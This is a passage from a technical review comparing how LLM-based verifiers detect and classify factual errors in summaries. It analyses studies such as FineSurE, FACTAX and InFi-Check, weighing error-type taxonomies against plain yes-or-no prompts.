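But the differences are small. By the reasoning of Collot and colleagues, a true gap of 10 points between two summarizers would appear as 8.6 points with the plain question and 8.4 with nine categories and a reason. Faithfulness scores for whole summaries had a correlation with human scores of 0.856 with the plain question and 0.844 with nine categories and a reason, where 1 is a perfect match. The rankings of FRANK's summarizers from all five prompts had the same correlation with the human ranking, 0.933.

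Gaps this small could come from something other than the labels. Song and colleagues scored the models only on answers in a readable format, which left out 1.7% of cases for Llama-3-70B with the recommended prompt. Outputs can also vary between runs. In a separate test with GPT-4, agreement among three runs of FineSurE was 0.92 rather than 1, even with the randomness setting at zero.

The comparison also changed more than the number of labels. The nine-category prompts added step-by-step instructions, which the plain question lacked. Nor did the researchers try a yes-or-no question with a reason. The fairest pair is therefore the two prompts that asked for neither a reason nor a quotation, where the plain question led by 1.6 points. Adding a reason to the nine categories recovered 0.7 of those points, but it might have helped the plain question too. (Reasons don't always help. In the separate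 test for omissions, asking for one lowered the correlation with human scores for completeness from 0.775 to 0.664.)

No prompt used an intermediate set of labels, such as "supported", "contradicted" and "unsupported", so the experiment can't show whether a few broad criteria would do better than both the plain question and the long list. It also used only one model and one dataset of news summaries. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they tested FineSurE mainly on news, and they expect that other fields, such as medicine, may need different prompts.

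### Why keep the categories?

Song and colleagues recommend the prompt that uses the nine categories and asks for a reason, even though the plain yes-or-no question scored higher. They want the verifier to identify the type of error as well as detect it, and among the prompts that named error types, this one agreed most with people. They object to giving a whole summary one rating because that doesn't show how many sentences have problems or what the problems are.

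A yes-or-no answer for each sentence shows which sentences have problems and how many there are. The categories add the kind of problem, which the models identified poorly. GPT-4-turbo correctly labeled only half of the errors that introduced information from outside the article. A wrong label can lead an editor to make the wrong repair.

Totals for each error type are no more reliable, especially for rare types. Suppose that 1,000 errors include 400 entity errors and 10 link errors, and that the verifier mistakes 5% of the entity errors for link errors. It would report 20 false link errors, twice the number of real ones. The developer might then spend time on link errors even though they are rare.

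The model's one-sentence reason may be more useful to an editor than the error category. For example, "The source gives 2019" is enough to correct a date, whatever the error is called. But Song and colleagues didn't measure how often the reasons were right.

### Newer models and other prompts

FineSurE's scores come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and smaller models soon came close to some of those scores. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same nine categories in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, but showed the model one summary sentence at a time, which they found worked better. Without extra training, Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, reached 85.5% on FRANK's binary verdict, within a point of GPT-4-turbo's score. Alfano and colleagues didn't test a prompt without the categories.

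Scores from different studies can't be compared to measure progress, though. In *InFi-Check*, GPT-5 scored 76.5% on FRANK after the researchers converted the error types to a binary verdict, and GPT-4o scored 74.4%, 17 points below its score with FineSurE. The model and dataset had the same names in both studies, so much of that difference must come from the prompts and scoring.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Llama-3 comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest equivalent is in *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025), where a list of errors helped. The researchers tested four models on answers written from Wikipedia passages in five languages. One prompt contained only the question of whether the passages supported the answer. Another listed eight kinds of failure, such as contradicting a passage, drawing an illogical conclusion or changing the level of certainty,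 and included an instruction to answer "Not Supported" if any applied. Neither required the model to name the failure.

| Model | Plain question | With eight kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66.7% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.4% | 57.9% |

Balanced accuracy rose for every model, by 2.5 to 11.9 points. The models had more room to improve than in FineSurE's test, where the plain question already scored 92.9%. The list also came from the human annotators' guidelines and came with a rule that allowed direct inferences from the passages. Some of the gain may therefore come from telling the model which standard to apply rather than from naming many kinds of failure.

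Still, the result suggests a compromise in which the prompt lists error types but doesn't make the model choose between them. Several of the eight failures overlap. For example, one is information that is neither stated in the passages nor inferable from them, and another is new information that isn't in the passages. These would be hard to use as separate labels, but here either one leads to the same verdict.

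The human annotators had the same difficulty naming error types. In a first trial with seven types, Cruz Blandón and colleagues found very low agreement. Cutting the list to three raised Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement, only to 0.45. They then added a "challenging to determine" option and a flow chart to guide the decision, and agreement on the broad verdict rose to 0.81. In the finished dataset, agreement across the five languages ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 on the broad verdict, but from 0.18 to 0.63 on the detailed reason for it.

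Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same examples. One version chose among 11 types of hallucination, and the other only classified whether a hallucination was present. Both also marked the faulty words and wrote a correction. On the researchers' own test set, the version with types scored slightly higher on the binary verdict, 89.1% against 87.8%.

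On datasets from elsewhere, the version with types did better on a test of factual errors in answers to questions, but the binary version did better on two sets of summaries, which are closer to FineSurE's task. The binary version scored 84.6% against 81.4% on one set and 57.7% against 51.9% on the other, though the second pair of scores isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Xu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and functionality.

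The binary version, which did not ask the model to name the type of error, was also better at marking the faulty words and correcting them, the two tasks that matter most to an editor. On the researchers' own test set, its F1 for marking was 78.7%, against 76.0% for the version with types, and its corrections scored 81.9% against 78.0%.

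## FACTAX and UniSumEval: reducing the list to five

In 2024, two teams shortened lists of error types derived from FRANK. In *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind HAD, wanted a list that language models could use more easily. Their verifier, FACTAX, looks for five error types. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) cut FineSurE's nine categories to five to make them easier for people to use.

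FACTAX has five error types plus a label for correct summaries, so the model chooses among six labels. UniSumEval's five categories include "no error", so it has only four error types.

### Five types from many sets of labels

| FACTAX type | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicate | The event or relation conflicts with the source |
| Entity | A participant or its attributes conflict with the source |
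| Circumstance | The time, duration or place conflicts with the source |
| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing or to nothing |
| Addition | The source doesn't contain the information |

The first four types keep FRANK's names and roughly its definitions, and "addition" corresponds to FRANK's "out of article". Grammatical and discourse link errors become predicate errors. The list therefore shrinks only slightly, from FRANK's seven types to five.

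Xu and colleagues chose a short list because they think models can use a simple scheme more easily than a complex one. They also expect finer labels to be noisier, since the annotators of different datasets followed different standards.

The second reason has good support. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine datasets of labelled news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact. Four of the datasets named error types that the researchers could convert to a common scheme. It records whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic and whether it is in a noun phrase or the predicate, which gives four labels. Two more labels cover sentences that are wrong as a whole.

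FRANK and the dataset by Maynez and colleagues contain the same summaries of BBC articles, yet after conversion to AggreFact's error types they had very different mixes of errors. Some of the difference comes from the conversion. For example, FRANK's "out of article" can apply to a noun phrase or a predicate, but AggreFact puts all such errors under noun phrases. Tang and colleagues also conclude that earlier studies drew the boundaries between types differently. When they inspected examples by hand, they often thought an error labelled intrinsic was extrinsic, or the reverse.

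Merging all the error types would not have removed every conflict between the datasets, because their binary labels also differed. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries labeled faithful in one dataset and unfaithful in another, and 98 of these were in both FRANK and the dataset by Maynez and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues then added noise of their own. For datasets in AggreFact, they started from AggreFact's labels rather than the original ones. They converted other datasets directly. The same original label can therefore end up as different FACTAX types, depending on the route:

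| Original label | AggreFact label | FACTAX type through AggreFact | FACTAX type if converted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Extrinsic noun phrase | Entity and addition | Entity |
| Out of article | Extrinsic noun phrase | Entity and addition | Addition |
| Predicate | Extrinsic predicate | Predicate and addition | Predicate |
| Grammatical | Extrinsic predicate | Predicate and addition | Predicate |
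| Circumstance | Intrinsic noun phrase | Entity | Circumstance |
| Coreference | Intrinsic noun phrase | Entity | Coreference |
| Discourse link | Intrinsic predicate | Predicate | Predicate |

In the example of the clinic that opened in 2019, FRANK's annotators could label the wrong year a circumstance error. AggreFact would relabel it an intrinsic noun phrase error, and FACTAX would then relabel it an entity error, even though FACTAX has a type for circumstances. The same mistake in the dialogue summaries that Gao and colleagues labelled would remain a circumstance error, because those summaries aren't in AggreFact.

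Starting from FRANK's original labels would have avoided this inconsistency. It doesn't affect the tests with GPT-3.5 below, which scored only whether a summary was faithful, but it does affect the models that Xu and colleagues later trained on these labels.

### One prompt, read whole or in windows

FACTAX uses a single prompt that defines all six labels in a line or two each, whereas Ferracane and colleagues ran a separate prompt for each error type. The model first writes a few sentences of reasoning about whether the summary has errors, then assigns one or more labels. The summary passes if the model finds none of the five error types.

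The prompt explicitly allows a correct summary to leave out important information, which is useful because models often flag missing details as errors. It is stricter about additions than the researchers' definition because it omits their exception for anything that clearly follows by common sense.

One failure that Xu and colleagues describe shows why the exception matters. In a chat, Ana asks Catherine whether she wants to visit their grandmother the next day, and Catherine replies that it would be nice and that she'll call when she wakes up. The summary says that both are going. Human annotators accepted this, but the model labeled it an entity error because only Ana had said she wanted to go. The model misjudged how much a reader may infer, and having fewer error types to choose from didn't prevent the mistake.

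A second version of FACTAX divides the summary into windows of about 30 words and checks each one separately. The summary passes only if every window passes. Xu and colleagues expected a model reading a long summary all at once to overlook errors scattered across it. They didn't check single sentences because a pronoun may refer to something in the previous sentence, and without that context the model reported errors that weren't there.

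Checking a summary window by window also gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of faithful windows, and these errors are independent, a faithful 120-word summary split into four windows passes only 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

### Five types against a plain question

Xu and colleagues compared both versions with two simpler prompts on the same GPT-3.5 model. In the first, they asked whether the article supports all the information in the summary, and the model answered yes or no. In the second, they asked the same question but told the model to explain its reasoning step by step before answering. Each figure is an average of three runs.

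| Summaries of | Plain question | Plain question with reasoning | FACTAX | FACTAX with windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 60.03 | 56.20 | 68.97 | 68.92 |
| BBC articles | 69.39 | 66.21 | 72.21 | 69.82 |
| Dialogues | 66.85 | 61.59 | 62.76 | 64.15 |
| Government reports | 41.40 | 40.73 | 40.54 | 48.36 |
| Stories | 44.63 | 42.64 | 45.93 | 48.06 |
| **Overall** | 56.46 | 53.47 | 58.08 | 59.94 |

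The overall score is hard to interpret because it averages two different measures. The first three rows give balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50. The rows for reports and stories give correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100, where guessing scores about 0.

Averaging the two measures separately is more informative. The plain question averages 65.4 in balanced accuracy, FACTAX 68.0, and FACTAX with windows 67.6. Their average correlations are 43.0, 43.2 and 48.2, respectively. The five types therefore raised accuracy slightly and correlation hardly at all. Adding windows helped most with the government reports and slightly with stories and dialogues, but lowered the score for BBC articles.

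The gain from windows may have little to do with error types. Xu and colleagues never tried the plain question with windows. They also shortened the long reports and stories differently for the two versions. FACTAX received one condensed extract for the whole summary, while the windowed version received five sentences chosen for each window. Better extracts could explain some or all of the improvement.

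FACTAX's lead over the plain question when both read the summary whole depends on the CNN and *Daily Mail* row. Without it, the plain question averages 55.6 over the other four rows and FACTAX 55.4. That row combines four datasets, and on two of them the plain question did much better:

| Dataset | Summaries | Plain question | FACTAX | FACTAX with windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope | 34 | 90.19 | 78.44 | 85.31 |
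| SummEval | 200 | 79.78 | 67.43 | 72.98 |
| FRANK | 175 | 54.82 | 62.82 | 67.09 |
| CLIFF | 150 | 65.13 | 68.71 | 70.71 |

The average of these scores, weighted by number of summaries, is 68.7 for the plain question and 67.0 for FACTAX, the reverse of the published ranking. Xu and colleagues apparently pooled all the summaries before calculating balanced accuracy. When a dataset has few errors, each one strongly affects that dataset's score but has much less effect on the pooled score.

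Both methods are defensible, and pooling keeps a few errors in a small dataset from changing the result much. But if both news rows used the weighted average, the overall scores would be 58.4 for the plain question, 57.6 for FACTAX and 60.4 for FACTAX with windows. Only FACTAX with windows scores higher than the plain question under both methods.

The error types do better against the prompt that asks for reasoning. This is the closer comparison, because FACTAX also asks for reasoning before the answer. FACTAX scored higher in every row except government reports, where it was 0.2 points behind. Without the list of error types, asking GPT-3.5 to reason lowered its score in all five rows. The list may have helped by specifying what to reason about.

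However, besides the definitions, FACTAX's prompt also contains the rule about missing information, which neither simpler prompt includes. Tang and colleagues, who tested the same two simple prompts on ChatGPT, note that rewording a prompt can change the model's scores substantially. A fairer test would have included that rule in the plain question too.

Each of these comparisons is between a prompt that lists error types and one that doesn't. Xu and colleagues didn't test FACTAX against a prompt with seven or nine types, so their results can't support their claim that a simple scheme is easier for models.

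These results and FineSurE's, where the plain question beat nine categories, do not together show that five types are better than nine, because the experiments differed. FineSurE used a stronger model on single sentences, and its plain question left little room for improvement. GPT-3.5, judging whole summaries, reached 54.8% on the part of FRANK it was tested on, barely better than guessing, so it had far more to gain from any extra guidance.

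### Stronger models and trained ones

On the three domains measured by balanced accuracy, GPT-4o with the FACTAX prompt averaged 71.8%, compared with 68.0% for GPT-3.5. Nearly all of the improvement came from dialogues, where the score rose from 62.8% to 74.6%. On CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries it rose by less than a point, and on BBC summaries it fell by about one. Llama-3-70B averaged 70.9%, but the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 58.1% and scored 50.4% on the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, about the same as guessing.

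Xu and colleagues didn't give any of these other models the plain question. The scores show that FACTAX works better with a capable model, but without that comparison we can't tell whether a capable model still benefits from the list. We also can't tell whether the smallest models struggled because six labels were too many or because the task was too hard for them under any prompt.

The researchers also tried adding worked examples of each error type to the prompt. They left the examples out because the average gain was only 0.06 points and a few examples could make the model report errors too often.

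Next they trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on the converted datasets, one on yes-or-no answers alone and the other on those answers plus the error types, where the data had them. Both then answered the same yes-or-no question about new summaries.

| Test data | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and types |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| BBC summaries (Wang and colleagues) | 62.7% | 63.0% |
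| BBC summaries (Cao and colleagues) | 72.5% | 67.4% |
| Dialogues | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| **Average over the three domains** | 73.4% | 73.9% |

The half-point average gain includes a gain of 3.5 points on dialogues and a loss of 5.1 on one set of BBC summaries. HAD had similarly mixed results. The version with types also had more training prompts, about 26,000 rather than 16,000, because many summaries appeared once with each kind of question.

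A third version, with another 100,000 artificial examples, allows a more direct comparison because Xu and colleagues asked the same trained model about the same summaries in two ways. For this version, the form of the question made almost no difference to the average score, which was 75.1% when they asked for a verdict and 75.4% when they asked for error types and counted any type as "unfaithful".

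The models were still poor at naming error types. On the dialogue summaries labelled by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o gave exactly the right set of types for 9.8% of the unfaithful summaries, and the trained models did so for about 15%. This measure is very strict because a summary can contain several errors and the conversion seems to give extrinsic errors two labels, such as entity and addition. GPT-4o named at least one correct type in 76.3% of cases.

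GPT-4o's F1 scores varied widely by error type. They were 60.4% for entity errors, 46.5% for additions, 34.4% for predicate errors, 18.2% for circumstance errors and 10.0% for coreference errors. Dropping FRANK's two rarest error types would not have fixed this, because FACTAX's five types include the two lowest-scoring ones.

A model can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. One summary of a research meeting attributed a doctoral student's remark to "the team", and the human annotator objected to this. The model also rejected the summary, but its explanation was that nobody had mentioned a person in Grenada working on the topic, although one of the speakers had. A binary score counts this as a success, but an editor who followed the explanation would correct the wrong thing.

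### UniSumEval's shorter list

UniSumEval contains 2,025 summaries by nine language models. The source texts range from news and how-to guides to medical papers and meetings. Some of UniSumEval's researchers had worked on FineSurE. The paper reduced FineSurE's categories to make the task more intuitive and feasible for human annotators.

Their examples describe an invented library built in 1910 inside a park. Slightly adapted, they are:

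| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of article | The source doesn't contain the information | The library was the first to lend books online. |
| Entity | A wrong name, number, pronoun or main subject | The Jefferson School has many rare books. |
| Relation | A wrong verb, preposition or adjective | The library stands beside a park. |
| Sentence | The whole sentence contradicts the source | The library is a modern structure. |

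The shorter list removes some of FRANK's difficult choices. A wrong pronoun is now an entity error, and so is a wrong year if annotators treat it as a wrong number. But the last example could still be a relation error as well as a sentence error, because "modern" is a wrong adjective. Even four types can be confusing if some describe which word is wrong and others describe how much of the sentence is wrong.

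Lee and colleagues did not measure the effect of shortening the list, as no group of annotators used the nine original categories for comparison. Three annotators first decided whether each sentence had an error and only then chose a type. The published agreement, an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, is for the first decision. The paper does not report agreement on the types, which a shorter list should improve most.

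The researchers did vary how much help annotators received from a language model. When only the relevant passages of the source were highlighted, alpha was 0.28. It rose to 0.55 when annotators also saw a model's verdict, and to 0.63 when they saw its reason as well. A short list alone was evidently not enough for good agreement on these texts, many of which were long or technical.

Some of the improvement in agreement may come from annotators simply accepting the model's suggestions, since they saw the same ones. They accepted the model's verdict in 96% of their judgments. They did reject 19.3% of the errors it reported, compared with 2.6% of the sentences it passed, and Lee and colleagues included sentences with deliberately wrong verdicts to catch careless workers. Still, an alpha obtained this way is weaker evidence of independent agreement than FRANK's.

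Claude 2.1 gave the verdicts, using a prompt with the five categories. Lee and colleagues didn't test that prompt against a plain question either. When they compared automatic verifiers with the human labels, the one that used a language model to judge each sentence was prompted only to check whether the document supported that sentence. That verifier's correlation with human scores ranged from 0.38 for science fiction to 0.63 for news.

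The four types were still detailed enough to reveal differences between summarizers. Commercial models such as GPT-4-turbo made few intrinsic errors, and made relation errors only in long dialogues. A developer could learn this from a short list if the annotators applied it consistently.

### Coverage with three principles

Shortening a list may also leave some errors without a label. Neither FACTAX nor UniSumEval has an "other" category, so their labels can't show how often an error fits none of the types.

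*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) measured coverage for an even shorter list, but its verifiers checked step-by-step reasoning, such as solutions to arithmetic problems, rather than the faithfulness of a text to a source. They checked whether each step was relevant to the problem, whether its calculations were correct, and whether it was logically consistent with the earlier steps.

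Eight people annotated solutions to school mathematics problems, general knowledge questions and puzzles about coin flips. They judged each step against each of the three principles separately, and also said whether the step was correct overall. Fewer than 2% of the errors they marked were not covered by any of the three principles.

This result is encouraging for broad criteria, but it is partly due to how broadly the study defined them. The annotators' instructions for logical consistency included whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which covers most reasoning errors. The study asked the language model only whether a step contradicted an earlier one. A step can be a bad inference without contradicting anything, so the coverage figure applies to the principles as the annotators used them, not to the verifier's prompts.

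Coverage is also little evidence that people or models can apply the criteria well. Agreement between annotators varied widely, even on whether calculations were correct. The verifiers' scores correlated only weakly with human judgments of relevance and logical consistency. In the coin puzzles, for example, the relevance verifier gave lower scores to steps in which someone did not flip the coin, although those steps are needed to work out which side is up.

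Longer lists can have high coverage too, as FRANK's seven types covered nearly all the errors of the summarizers of its time. If a similar result held for faithfulness, three criteria and seven types would both cover nearly all errors, and the choice between them would depend on how reliably people and models could apply each list.

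## InFi-Check: training a verifier to name the error

A prompt gives a model a line or so on each error type, while training can give it thousands of examples. *InFi-Check* makes the strongest current case for training on fine error types. It argues that a binary verdict is little help in correcting a text, because it doesn't show which part is wrong, what kind of mistake it is or what the source says instead. The paper trains two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to supply all three.

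A verifier needs a list of error types only to name the kind of mistake. It could quote the source and correct the sentence without one, so the evidence for using error types has to be separated from the evidence for the rest of the output.

### Planting an error of a known type

Human labels for error types are scarce and noisy. The researchers therefore made their own examples by planting errors in correct summaries, which meant that they knew the type of each error in advance. They did this in five stages:

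1. A language model summarizes a news or encyclopedia article in 100 to 200 words.
2. A second model lists the source sentences that support each summary sentence. Three models vote on whether the support is sufficient, and a model rewrites any sentence that fails.
3. A model receives an error type and a recipe for producing it. It analyses the summary, picks something to change and explains why the change would make the summary wrong.
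4. The model writes the damaged summary and leaves the other sentences alone.
5. The pipeline turns the evidence, the explanation and the original sentence into a model answer for the verifier to learn.

The six error types are FRANK's without the grammatical one, and there are nine recipes for planting them.

| Error type | Recipes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Swap the event or relation, or turn a forecast into a fact | A company that forecast growth has now grown |
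| Entity | Swap a name or thing, or shorten a precise phrase too far | "Net revenue attributable to the parent company" becomes "net revenue" |
| Circumstance | Swap the circumstances | Ten students and two teachers killed become two students and ten teachers |
| Coreference | Swap a pronoun, or merge two sentences under one subject | A newspaper, rather than the district attorney, declines to comment |
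| Discourse link | Reverse the order or logic of two events | A strike ends after a studio delays its films, instead of before |
| Out of article | Add an unsupported detail to a true sentence | A man who fought off attackers becomes a famous swordsman |

Some of these labels are disputable conventions. The death toll counts as a circumstance here, but Ma and colleagues classed a changed quantity as an entity error. The sentence about the newspaper declining to comment could equally be labelled an entity error, since it names the wrong participant.

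The training set contains 15,660 examples, including undamaged summaries labelled "no error". Annotators examined 100 of the examples and found a problem in 22. Most of the problems were in the original summary or the evidence, and only one example had the wrong error type.

The verifier learns to answer sentence by sentence. In one example, a summary dates a column in Munich to 1714, but the source gives 1638. The model answer quotes the source sentence and marks the summary sentence as unsupported. It then points to the year, explains the mistake, corrects the sentence and labels the mistake a circumstance error.

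In this format, the model gives its yes-or-no answer before the reason and the error type, so the type it names cannot influence its verdict on the same sentence. If the types improve that verdict, they must do so through training.

### Results on planted errors

The test set has 519 summaries of other articles, 252 of them clean. Guessing among the seven classes would score 14.3% in balanced accuracy. Without worked examples, GPT-5 scored 49.1%, GPT-4o 60.5% and the untrained Llama model 17.7%. After training, Llama scored 90.9% and Qwen 92.3%. One worked example raised GPT-4o's score to 64.7%, the best result for any untrained model, but three or five examples lowered it to about 56%.

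GPT-5 passed only 41% of the clean summaries, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. This accounts for 6 of the 11 points between their scores, so GPT-5's low score doesn't mean that it missed half of the errors. Some of its rejections may have been correct. Three annotators checked 140 test items and found two bad labels, both among the 20 supposedly clean summaries in the sample. That error rate of one in ten comes from a tiny sample and is far too low to explain GPT-5's result.

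Some of the large models' other mistakes were only in how they labeled an error. Given one worked example, DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled only 10 of the 64 coreference errors correctly, but it labeled another 38 as entity errors. This mislabeling would matter little to an editor, because the model still detected those errors.

GPT-4o, also with one worked example, labeled 18 of the 30 reversed-link errors "no error", while the trained Llama model did so once. This is the best evidence in the study that examples of a specific error type can teach a model to detect errors it would otherwise miss. However, reversed links are rare in real summaries, and they make up a seventh of the test's total weight.

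### From seven classes to two

The researchers also regrouped the answers into four classes and into two after the verdict. The four classes are errors within a statement, errors between statements, additions from outside the article, and "no error". The two classes are "hallucinated" and "no error". For the results in the table, the researchers gave the untrained models one worked example.

| Model | Seven classes | Four classes | Two classes |
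|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| o3 | 60.8% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.2% | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| Trained Llama | 90.9% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| Trained Qwen | 92.3% | 93.9% | 93.5% |

(The four-class figures for the trained models are averages of their published scores for each class. The averages printed in the paper, 93.3% and 95.0%, don't match those scores.)

Merging the classes after the models have given their verdicts closes most of the gap between GPT-4o and the trained Llama model. GPT-4o was 26 points behind with seven classes, 13 behind with four and 4 behind with two. So most of the Llama model's original lead came from naming errors rather than detecting them.

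Grouping the errors into four classes helped DeepSeek much less than grouping them into two, because the four classes separate entity errors from coreference errors. Merging just those two types would credit DeepSeek with 63 of the 85 errors instead of 25. As with FRANK's human annotators, merging labels helps only if they are the ones being confused with each other.

The remaining 4 points come from detection. The trained Llama model caught 98.1% of the planted errors and GPT-4o caught 88.4%, while GPT-4o passed slightly more of the clean summaries (91.7% against 89.3%). The difference looks much larger elsewhere in *InFi-Check*, which reports recall of over 91% for the trained models and 60.2% for the best untrained model. The paper defends the trained models' extra false alarms on the ground that missing an error is worse. But its recall figures also count an error as missed when the model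 detects it and gives it the wrong name.

The trained Llama model rejected 25 clean summaries and labeled 13 of them "coreference error". The researchers found that the trained models often flagged acceptable compression, such as mentioning one exhibit to represent a museum's whole list. Since two of the recipes create errors by shortening phrases or merging sentences, the models may have learned to treat compression itself as a sign of error.

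### Natural errors

To see whether the trained models had only learned the style of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which planted the original errors, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 plant a new set using the same nine recipes. The trained models fell to about 81%, but GPT-4o fell further, to 44.2%, and o3 to 45.3%. The trained models had evidently learned more than the style of the original generators, but they could still have done well on both sets by learning the recipes.

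On FRANK, whose errors come from real summarizers, the trained Qwen model scored 77.2% on the binary verdict, about level with GPT-5 (76.5%) and with DeepSeek-V3.2 given one worked example (77.1%). Training raised Qwen's score by 7 points, from the 70.2% it reached with one worked example.

It would be easy to read this as a lead of 43 points over GPT-5 shrinking to less than one because the errors were natural. Two things changed at once, however, since the planted-error test had seven classes and this one had two. The appendix contains figures that allow the two changes to be separated:

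| Model | FRANK, error types | FRANK, binary verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 76.7% |
| o3 | 29.8% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.7% | 78.2% |
| Trained Llama | 35.5% | 78.9% |
| Trained Qwen | 38.7% | 80.8% |

On the binary verdict, the trained models led GPT-4o by 2 to 4 points on the natural errors in FRANK, about the same as on planted errors. But their lead in naming the error fell from more than 26 points on planted errors to between 4 and 7 on natural ones.

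Even those few points are uncertain, because the researchers apparently scored the trained models and the large ones on different numbers of cases. The published percentages for circumstance errors are all multiples of 1/87 for the trained models and of 1/109 for the large ones.

The noise in FRANK's type labels lowers every score and narrows real differences between models. But the trained Llama model correctly named all of the planted additions and only 9.5% of FRANK's. In the recipe, an addition is an extra detail added to a true sentence. A real summarizer may instead replace the right first name with an invented one, which looks much more like an entity error. The model seems to have learned this scheme's boundaries between error types very well, but they only partly match those FRANK's annotators used.

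### Why the FRANK scores differ between studies

All of these FRANK scores are lower than those in several other studies, and the prompt can't be the only reason. The 7-billion-parameter version of *MiniCheck* (2024), a verifier that only answers whether a source supports a claim and names no error types, scored 84.6% on FRANK when Alfano and colleagues tested it but 70.8% in *InFi-Check*.

*InFi-Check* uses an unusual scoring rule, described in its appendix, that counts a prediction as correct if it matches any annotator's label. If two annotators marked an entity error and the third marked none, "no error" would be correct, although it would be wrong under a majority vote. The researchers adopted the rule because several error types can apply to one example, and then reduced the types to "hallucinated" or "factual" for the same reason.

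A lenient rule should raise scores, so something else must be lowering them, most likely the unit being scored. Alfano and colleagues judged one sentence at a time, whereas *InFi-Check* seems to score whole summaries, where a false alarm on any sentence makes an error-free summary fail.

The paper is also inconsistent about what it measured. The caption to its main FRANK results describes them as binary, but an appendix describes them as fine-grained and gives the separate binary figures in the table above. The caption is more plausible, because accuracy on the error types themselves was below 40%.

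### Which part of the training helps?

The researchers removed parts of the model answers and retrained Llama. Each version still had to name the error type, and the scores are for seven-class classification on planted errors.

| What the model learns to write besides the type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Evidence, reason and correction for each sentence | 90.9% |
| The same without reasons and corrections | 75.0% |
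| The same without evidence | 69.9% |
| Evidence, reason and correction for the summary as a whole | 61.2% |
| Nothing | 20.6% |

A model trained only on the type labels for thousands of errors scored 20.6%, no better than the untrained model with one worked example (23.8%), so it learned almost nothing from the labels, even about naming errors. It learned to use the names only when it was also trained to go through the summary sentence by sentence and find the relevant part of the source.

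The opposite test would remove the error types and keep the rest of the output. *InFi-Check* comes close by training a version of Qwen on the same examples with only two labels. Scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. On FRANK's binary verdict, this version scored 72.0%, compared with 80.8% for the full version and 72.3% for untrained Qwen with a binary prompt. On six other datasets with binary labels, it averaged 69.9%, compared with 83.7% for the full version and 73.6% for the untrained model. Training on binary labels therefore made the model slightly worse on texts unlike its training data.

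The researchers conclude that the fine-grained types are the key to generalization. But they credit the improvement to the types together with the evidence, reasons, corrections and sentence-by-sentence analysis, and the binary version apparently lost all of these at once. The parts other than the types could account for most of the difference, given how much they mattered in the first experiment.

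The comparison in HAD is better controlled, because both versions wrote corrections, and there the types brought no consistent gain in the binary verdict.

An editor most needs a good correction, and the trained models did well at this. The researchers had another language model check each model's corrections in the cases where that model had found the right sentence and error type. The checker judged 1.8% of the trained Llama model's corrections wrong, 0.9% of the trained Qwen model's, and 2.4% of GPT-4o's, over a smaller set of cases for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's result shows that a model can write good corrections without training on error types.

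### Types from a larger model, or from the model itself

Planting errors is one way to get typed examples. Another is to have a large model label real summaries, as in the FineSumFact dataset. Llama-3-70B judged about 100,000 summaries from ten language models with prompts like FineSurE's, and Llama-3-8B then learned from its answers. The dataset's creators varied how much detail those answers contained:

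| Training answers | Balanced accuracy | Correlation with human scores for summaries | Correlation with human ranking of summarizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | 73.0% | 0.628 | 0.649 |
| Label and reason | 71.9% | 0.628 | 0.825 |
| Error type and reason | 73.4% | 0.625 | 0.865 |

Adding error types made almost no difference to the verdict. Only the ranking of summarizers clearly improved, and most of that gain came when reasons were added, before the error types. The ranking score also varied erratically. It reached 0.902 when the model trained on half the data, and the untrained model scored 0.663, higher than the model trained on binary labels.

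The smaller model did get better at naming errors. The share of its reported error types that matched the choice of at least one of FRANK's three annotators rose from 14% before training to 38% after. Its teacher, Llama-3-70B, named only about half of FRANK's errors correctly with FineSurE's prompt.

Alfano and colleagues' method does not need a larger model. A model writes a faithful and an unfaithful summary of the same how-to article, judges each sentence using the nine categories, and trains on its own correct judgments. It repeats this cycle several times. The model still outputs a category for each error, but the training only checks whether it was right to call the sentence faithful or unfaithful. If it called a wrong date an entity error, for example, that judgment would stay in the training data.

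They also compared two ways of producing the unfaithful summaries. In the direct way, which resembles *InFi-Check*'s, a model plants an error of a named type in each sentence. In the indirect way, nobody chooses the error types, and a model rewrites the entire article so that it gives contradictory instructions, then summarizes the rewritten version.

Averaged over three mixes of training languages, the indirect method raised the balanced accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 10.6 points, compared with 7.2 for planted errors. Because the small model was bad at planting errors, the researchers also had a 72-billion-parameter model plant them, but the gain was still only 9.6 points. These scores are for the binary verdict, and GPT-4o and Claude may plant errors more skilfully than either Qwen model. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a verifier must be trained on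 errors of carefully chosen types to detect them.

### Training on binary labels alone

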